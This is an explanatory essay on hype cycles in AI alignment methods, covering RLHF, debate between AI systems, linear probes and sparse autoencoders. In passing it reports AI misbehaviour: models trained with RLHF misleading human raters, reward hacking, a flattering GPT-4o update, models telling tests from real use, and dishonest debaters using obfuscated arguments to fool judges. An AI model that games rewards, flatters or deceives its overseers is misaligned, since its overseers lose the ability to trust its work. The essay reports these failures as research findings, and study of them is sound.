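# Hype cycles around new AI alignment methods, from RLHF to sparse autoencoders

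## The methods, the tests and what counts as a hype cycle

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls a system aligned to the extent that it tends to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. Those people may be its developers, its users or society as a whole. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed many alignment methods. Several quickly attracted a lot of people, but later tests showed that the methods did less than those people had hoped.

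Most of this work concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Developers train it on huge amounts of text until it can answer questions, write code or summarise a document. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell what the model will do by reading them, which is much of the reason alignment takes research and not just careful programming.

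### Why nobody can check an alignment method directly

Researchers who want to make a model more capable can check fairly easily whether a change has worked by training the model, running a benchmark and comparing the scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that alignment has no such feedback loop. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance and watch. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests, the results of experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave, and readings from inside the network. They then have to judge how much these measurements reveal about what the system would do, and reasonable experts can disagree about that.

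Another difficulty is that people may be unable to grade the work of systems more capable than today's. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human supervisor could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's wishes or is safe to run. The team, which was at OpenAI, studied the problem by analogy, using a small model in place of the human. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's level, then measured how much this closed the gap between the weak model and a properly supervised GPT-4. On language tasks it typically closed about half the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when they added a training term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment practice.

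Burns and colleagues acknowledged limits to the analogy. Small models' mistakes may differ from those of human supervisors. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work, whereas a future system may have no superhuman examples to learn from.

Meanwhile, the tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), two Anthropic models could, when asked, distinguish the institute's simulated research-sabotage scenarios from records of real use, but no model did much better than chance on ordinary coding tasks run through the institute's test software.

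Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, where misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Any claim that a method will keep a superhuman system safe is therefore an extrapolation, and one that can easily go too far.

### A worked example: detecting harmful requests

A smaller, more practical problem can introduce the vocabulary of testing. Suppose a company wants to know when someone asks its chatbot for help in doing harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, studied this problem in Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model.

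As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Gemma 2 9B, each activation has a few thousand entries. If it had only two, one could plot it as a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow across the sheet. The same geometry applies with thousands of entries. Much interpretability research rests on the hope that some directions correspond to properties people care about. For example, activations from harmful requests might lie further along a certain direction than activations from harmless ones.

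A linear probe finds such a direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight of its own and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

x₁ to x_d are the entries of the activation. Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Since a prompt has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens, while Smith and colleagues generally got the best results by taking the maximum. Either way, the probe adds little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

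Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from a public collection called HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They also turned some alarming prompts into harmless tasks, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave them 4,046 training examples. In an early version of the data, only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks without learning anything about harm. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison.

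An out-of-distribution test is meant to expose such shortcuts. It scores the probe on a different kind of data from the training data, whereas an ordinary test uses new examples of the same kind. The team assembled 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were not used in training. The linear probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 0.999, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

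Even a figure like that covers only the differences the testers thought to include. Kramár and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the Gemma study, later built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. New designs dealt with the length problem, and these findings led Google to deploy probes in Gemini. But the techniques did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

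Detecting harmful requests is also a downstream task, meaning one that people can define and score without reference to the method being tested. Such tasks matter because most methods come with their own measures of success. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned parts, and researchers can grade them on how closely the sum matches the original. A close match doesn't show that the parts are useful for anything. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about one set of comparisons, criticizes most studies of sparse autoencoders for stopping at measures like this one.

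The remaining term is baseline, the simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. In the Gemma study, the baseline was the linear probe. Smith and colleagues had some reason to expect that probes built on sparse autoencoders would perform better out of distribution, but they performed worse. The better versions were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of data, so without a baseline and an out-of-distribution set, the project might well have been judged a success for sparse autoencoders.

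### The six methods

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly; researchers took notice in 2017, and ChatGPT made the method widely known at the end of 2022.
- Debate, which drew attention from 2018, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) arrived at the end of 2022 and trains a probe without any labels, by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.
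- Steering vectors, popular from 2023, are directions that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which became a centre of interpretability research in late 2023, are small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries (latents) researchers hope will each stand for one concept.
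- Activation verbalisers are language models that researchers train to describe another model's activations in ordinary words; early versions date from 2024, and interest was still growing in 2026.

RLHF and debate work on a model's outputs, while the other four methods work on its activations. Debate is also a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls debate the most widely known of these methods.

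### What counts as a hype cycle

People often use "hype" as little more than an insult, and the best-known picture of a hype cycle, the consultancy Gartner's curve of inflated expectations and disillusionment, was not drawn with alignment research in mind. To be of any use here the term needs parts that one can look up. A method has gone through a hype cycle if the record shows all of the following:

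- a rise in papers, people or money;
- a gap between what its proponents claimed and what anyone had tested;
- a public correction, in which researchers state that the method delivers less than they or others had hoped.

Papers are the easiest evidence of a rise to count, but the counts are easy to misread. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that papers on reinforcement learning at five large conferences rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, and suggests that RLHF and related work account for some of the recent growth. But the label also includes game-playing and robotics, so we can't tell from the total how much of the growth came from RLHF. *Paper Espresso* (2026) instead tracks each topic's monthly share of papers, which allows for the growth of the whole field. It finds that RLHF made up about a quarter of reinforcement-learning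 papers in mid-2024, and that GRPO, a newer training algorithm, then displaced it, reaching about 65 per cent by early 2025.

A fall like that may reflect disappointment, but researchers also stop writing about methods that have become routine, and by 2023 RLHF was already a core part of how companies trained their assistants. *Paper Espresso* also reports that AI topics lose half their prominence within a month of peaking. This is hard to take at face value because a topic can qualify with as few as 15 papers. The prominence of such a small topic varies a lot from month to month, so its highest month is nearly always followed by a drop.

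*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) offers a short reporting form that is useful for comparing claims with tests. Authors state the level of their claim (the model, a single response, an interaction with a user, or deployment in the world) and list separately what they measured. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. Much the same form can be applied to older work, such as research on linear probes. The claim that probes separate harmful from harmless prompts in the Gemma datasets has direct evidence. The claim that they can help protect a commercial product needed the later work on long prompts and other realistic conditions. Nobody has been able to test the claim that they would reveal the bad intentions of a superhuman system. It also matters who made the claim, since a cautious paper can have readers who overstate its results. A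 gap should count only where a specific person or group claimed more than the tests supported.

The harmful-requests study ended in a fairly clear public correction. Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising" fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, and they speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They were moving most of their effort elsewhere but did not declare the method worthless. They were well placed to judge, since seven of them were among the eight people who wrote *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), an earlier paper that presented a better way to train sparse autoencoders.

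A single negative result is weaker evidence of a correction, because a correction requires someone to draw a conclusion about the method as a whole. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that combining sparse autoencoders with baselines gave no consistent gain over baselines alone, but leaves open the possibility that sparse autoencoders may be useful on other tasks. If researchers stop working on a method and publish nothing about why, there is no correction to find.

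In ordinary trial and error, unlike in a hype cycle, claims stay within the evidence throughout, so readers are not misled if a method fails. The two can look much the same from outside, because in both people crowd into a promising idea, the tests go badly, and somebody publishes the bad news. Burns and colleagues described their techniques as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate as a line of research and adds in the same sentence that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

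Trial and error depends on finding the errors. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics could recover because its hypotheses were easy to test, whereas a mistaken verdict that an advanced AI is safe might come to light only after its release. That worry concerns overall judgements about very capable systems, but researchers can test narrower claims on existing models, such as whether a sparse autoencoder helps to detect harmful requests. For these claims, it is fair to ask why the comparison with a baseline did not come sooner.

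A method counts as having had a hype cycle only if it meets all three conditions, and some of the six may not. RLHF remains a standard part of training, so disappointment alone would describe its history poorly. Contrast-consistent search may have drawn too few people to have had much of a rise, and activation verbalisers are still gaining attention and may not yet have had a correction.

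## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2026

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. This works well for a video game, which already has a score, but much less well for summarising an article, because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. Most readers can still tell which of two summaries is better, and RLHF turns these judgements into a reward.

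*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did much to bring the idea to researchers working with large neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer could write a simple reward for this, but the robot would often find a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted. They linked this problem to the wider worry that AI systems may pursue objectives that don't match people's values. They wrote that being able to communicate our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing that worry.

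### How the method works

RLHF for a chatbot begins with a rater choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people compare things more consistently than they score them.

Developers then use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players:

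P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the rewards that the model gives to the two answers. If they are equal, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour means a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing the total of −log P(the answer the rater chose) over all the comparisons. If the model puts A two points ahead and the rater did choose A, the comparison adds only 0.13 to the total. If the rater chose B, it adds 2.13, and training pulls the two rewards back towards each other.

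Finally, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human has to read these answers, which is what makes the method affordable. It is also a weakness, because the reward model has learned from a limited sample and may give high scores to strange answers unlike any that the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

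objective = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training would give that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the original model would. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more probable loses 0.23 points of reward, and one that has become a thousand times more probable loses 0.69. The model can still change a great deal, but only where the reward model's score rises enough to offset the penalty.

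### From backflips to InstructGPT

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, not language models. The raters, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, compared video clips one to two seconds long. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for agents that never saw the true reward to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, which used it. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved at most of the games and beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which have no obvious reward formula, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

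Each result with human raters came from a single run, and the researchers supplied the feedback themselves for the backflips and two of the robotics tasks. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how reliably it works. The method sometimes failed in Pong when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on forever.

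Language models came later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-3, a model that could continue a text fluently but often ignored what users asked for. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came out of three rounds of work by about 40 contractors and the research team:

- The contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
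- The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking.
- The team ran reinforcement learning against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts from customers, with no new human labels.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the smallest, with 1.3 billion weights, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The figure for the largest model fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt showing it how to follow instructions, which is a fairer baseline. On tasks that required working only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

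InstructGPT's other results were weaker. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it was less toxic only when the prompt asked for respectful answers. It was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic ones. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was probably that it usually did what users said even when this could cause harm.

The main measure of InstructGPT's success was whether raters preferred its answers, which is close to what it had been trained for. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of 40 people. But a second group of raters can miss the same problems as the first. The tests of how often the model made up facts are better evidence, though contractors judged those as well.

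### Was RLHF promoted as a solution?

OpenAI presented the work as alignment. In January 2022 it made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers, and its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, credited their improvements to techniques from the company's alignment research. In the paper that followed, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had validated alignment techniques in the real world.

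The same paper describes the work as "a first step" and the models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". The team acknowledged that work on current systems did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They also said they had aligned the model to the preferences of a small group of contractors, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

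In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning its released models. But OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The method depends on people judging a model's work accurately, which gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI warned that models "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear". It proposed having AI help the evaluators, through methods such as debate that would build on RLHF.

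A year later, OpenAI said more bluntly in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that current techniques, with RLHF as the example, "will not scale to superintelligence", because humans won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It set up a new team and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

In both statements, which share an author, Jan Leike, OpenAI held that RLHF is not enough, but it thought it needed more in 2023 than in 2022. In 2022, the company expected that it could probably build AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research substantially "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". In 2023, it wrote that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs. The second statement concerns a harder target, so this isn't quite a reversal, and both plans rely on AI to do much of the research. Still, of the claims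 in these documents, the 2022 forecast comes closest to going beyond what had been tested. Nobody could have checked it at the time because, as OpenAI conceded, its models were not yet capable enough to be useful for such research.

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In January 2023 he defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into problems, perhaps fatal ones, because people are bad at evaluating the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But by his account, most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what would later go wrong with it. He worked on RLHF partly to get them interested in those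 problems.

Christiano also wrote that people should reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'". In his view, research on RLHF should count as alignment research only if somebody can argue that it addresses an important failure. He probably wrote this because some people were making the association.

I don't think "promoted as a solution" is fair to the people who developed RLHF, who repeatedly said in print that it was incomplete.

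OpenAI used "aligned" to describe a model that followed customers' instructions and satisfied its raters, but "alignment" also refers to the unsolved problem of keeping superhuman systems safe.

### ChatGPT and the charge of speeding up AI

When Christiano's post appeared, ChatGPT had been public for about two months. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, and its popularity promoted the method more than anything else had. Some people who worried about AI therefore regretted the research. They argued that if RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, it attracts investment and brings dangerous systems closer.

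Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought avoiding RLHF might also have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then scaled it up more abruptly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to OpenAI having trained it to converse with ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training it to imitate good dialogues would have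 had a very similar effect.

The commenters had some evidence to argue over. OpenAI had released two similar models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. But one commenter pointed out that the models may also have differed in their underlying training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. That claim rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done the imitation training badly. The InstructGPT results partly support each side, because raters liked the model trained only on demonstrations much better than GPT-3, and liked the models trained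 with reinforcement learning better still.

The two ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. Habryka was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are based on little more than intuition, and both are estimates of the effect of ChatGPT, of which RLHF was only a part. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

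Much depends on whether somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure that they would have, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that the only other laboratory with an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, much of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano did concede a different point. He had expected debate and similar successors to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in size. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. This seems to me the most serious objection to the research, because

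 the case for doing RLHF early was that it would let people start sooner on what came next.

### What later work found

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveyed the method's known problems. Companies had already used RLHF on GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat, but the paper's 32 authors found little public work that set out its flaws systematically. They judged that better practice could deal with 13 of the problems. They called the other 10 fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method that was no longer RLHF.

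The tractable problems include careless or unrepresentative raters, and raters who can't see enough to judge accurately. In one earlier experiment, raters watched a flat image of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and their viewpoint, which looked the same to them as grasping it.

One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly even with plenty of time. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors. Another is that one reward model can't represent people who disagree, so the majority's view tends to prevail. Pairwise comparisons also lose information, because they don't record how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose raters always value type A answers at 1, but value type B answers at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and at 0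 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula would therefore put A about 0.4 points ahead, and training would favour the worse option.

Casper and colleagues acknowledged in the survey that the line between the two groups is not sharp. Many of the problems also affect other ways of training AI, so not all of them are reasons to prefer another method. Part of the disagreement with Christiano is about names. He hoped for fundamental improvements to RLHF, such as raters who work with AI assistants, and the result could be called either better RLHF or its replacement. Casper and colleagues recommended using RLHF as one of several safeguards that fail in different ways, and did not call for companies to drop it.

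Reward over-optimisation is perhaps the best-known of the fundamental problems. A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, and the harder a developer trains against it, the more the model being trained exploits its flaws. The endless rallies in Pong were an example. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without the drift penalty often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The penalty helps, but when Ouyang and colleagues raised it to recover abilities that InstructGPT had lost, the reward fell significantly and the abilities never fully came back. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text worked better.

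A model that gets better at persuading raters without getting better at the task is harder to deal with than one that produces nonsense, which is easy to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were not right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Raters with more time or better tools might have done better, but commercial raters also work under time pressure.

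In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, although some testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI had warned of much the same failure in August 2022. Users noticed the problem quickly because flattery is easy to recognise. They would be less likely to notice a subtle error in work they couldn't check.

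### RLHF in the training of current models

Developers kept RLHF despite all this, but it now accounts for a smaller share of training. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can reward a model for correct answers without a learned model of human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model this way in January 2025, but still used reward models to make the finished version helpful and harmless. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, replaces only the reinforcement learning algorithm and works with either kind of reward. Its rapid spread is therefore little evidence of whether people had lost faith in human feedback.

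AI systems have also taken over some of the rating. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes at length how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to produce and grade training data. Human judgement still shapes the training because people write the document, but people no longer have to compare every pair of answers. Companies publish much less about their training than OpenAI did in 2022, so outsiders can't tell how many human comparisons go into a frontier model in 2026, or how much they affect the result.

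## Debate between AI systems, 2018 to 2026

RLHF needs raters who can tell good work from bad. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for anyone to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge thinks gave the most true, useful information.

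### The 2018 proposal

Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The systems learn by playing this game against themselves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. Debate is meant for training, so afterwards a developer can ask for an answer without a debate.

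Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The judge has followed only one line of argument about the two places, but if both sides played well, that line is evidence about what was left unsaid.

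The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, liars will tend to lose and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

Their theoretical support was an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program H, where "fast" means that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can settle the class of problems called P. If one system may offer evidence for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. With two debaters and one statement each, Alice can win on a question q if:

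there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfectly played debates settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time.

For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice must also split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 splits they reach a single number that the judge can test. This only works if Bob can always tell which half is wrong. The theorem ensures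 this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported measured results from only one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Without a debate, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had named in advance. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four, even though the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine possible lies worked. When the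 liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest player won on 74.4 per cent of images with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

The players in this experiment were untrained and chose their moves by search, with full access to the judge. More importantly, they could reveal only genuine pixels, whereas players arguing in sentences can make false or vague claims. The result therefore shows that an honest player can do well when nobody can fake the evidence, but it does not show that honesty wins arguments.

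### The obfuscated-arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human judges and debaters, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning suited them. To expose inconsistent answers, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments.

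Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. Exactly one step is flawed, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows there is a mistake because the conclusion is false, but cannot show the judge where it is. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong 99 per cent of the time. If the honest debater instead gives a sound argument of the same length, and the dishonest one insists that it contains a mistake, the judge sees almost exactly the same thing.

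Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks some number X, then claims that there are none below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent could reliably say which only if they were able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But as far as they could tell, less conspicuous versions were possible for every physics question they had been studying. The debater would find a relevant sub-claim that had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong, argue for it, and repeat. Eventually they would either be defending something true or have enough false premises to support nearly anything.

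Others had already warned that debate could fail where perfect play needs too much computation. The new finding was that people could cause this failure in ordinary language, with arguments that looked honest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument to support them. They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion that has a humanly understandable argument, however long, but now called this hope "overly optimistic".

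This stalled the work because people had no new rule to try. Barnes and Christiano recommended theory or machine learning experiments over more debates between humans. But the language models of the time debated poorly, because debate needed far larger models than Christiano had expected.

### Debates about a text that the judge can't see

Experiments resumed in 2022 and mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Irving and colleagues had suggested that researchers could study the supervision of superhuman systems before any existed by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. The debaters' advantage would then come from knowing more rather than from better reasoning.

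Parrish and colleagues tested debate in 2022 with human debaters and judges. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues, also using people, found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists likely reasons for the different outcomes. Parrish's judges could read the story for a short time, while Michael's never saw it. Michael's judges could also question the debaters and decide when to stop. However, the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

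Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in 2024, again with a text hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. This was encouraging because more persuasive debaters might instead have misled the judges.

Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

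Up to 2024, debate helped chiefly when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that some of the gain may come from finding evidence, not from better checking. A judge who can't read the text benefits from hearing debaters quote it, particularly if each quotes what the other leaves out. A person supervising a superhuman system may have all the evidence but be unable to follow it. Consultancy was also a fairly easy baseline to beat in many of these studies, because the researchers made the consultant defend an assigned answer even when it was wrong.

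### Prover-estimator debate and the safety case

Theorists had meanwhile revisited the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras described protocols in which the honest side needs only moderate computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem for protocols that break a question into smaller and smaller parts, and the same three researchers addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

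In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks its claim into sub-claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each sub-claim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues from that sub-claim until it reaches a claim a person can check.

If an argument has 100 sub-claims and nobody knows which one is false, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent probability of being true. Together these probabilities imply about one mistake, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To do better, the prover would have to point to a sub-claim for which 99 per cent is clearly wrong. It can't, because it doesn't know where the mistake is either, which is the same ignorance that previously made obfuscation work.

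Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, set out the assumptions behind the guarantee:

- small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not drastically change whether the main claim holds;
- a true claim must have a proof that breaks down, in a manageable number of stages, into pieces that a limited but reliable checker can verify;
- the estimator must have learned the best response to the prover's strategy.

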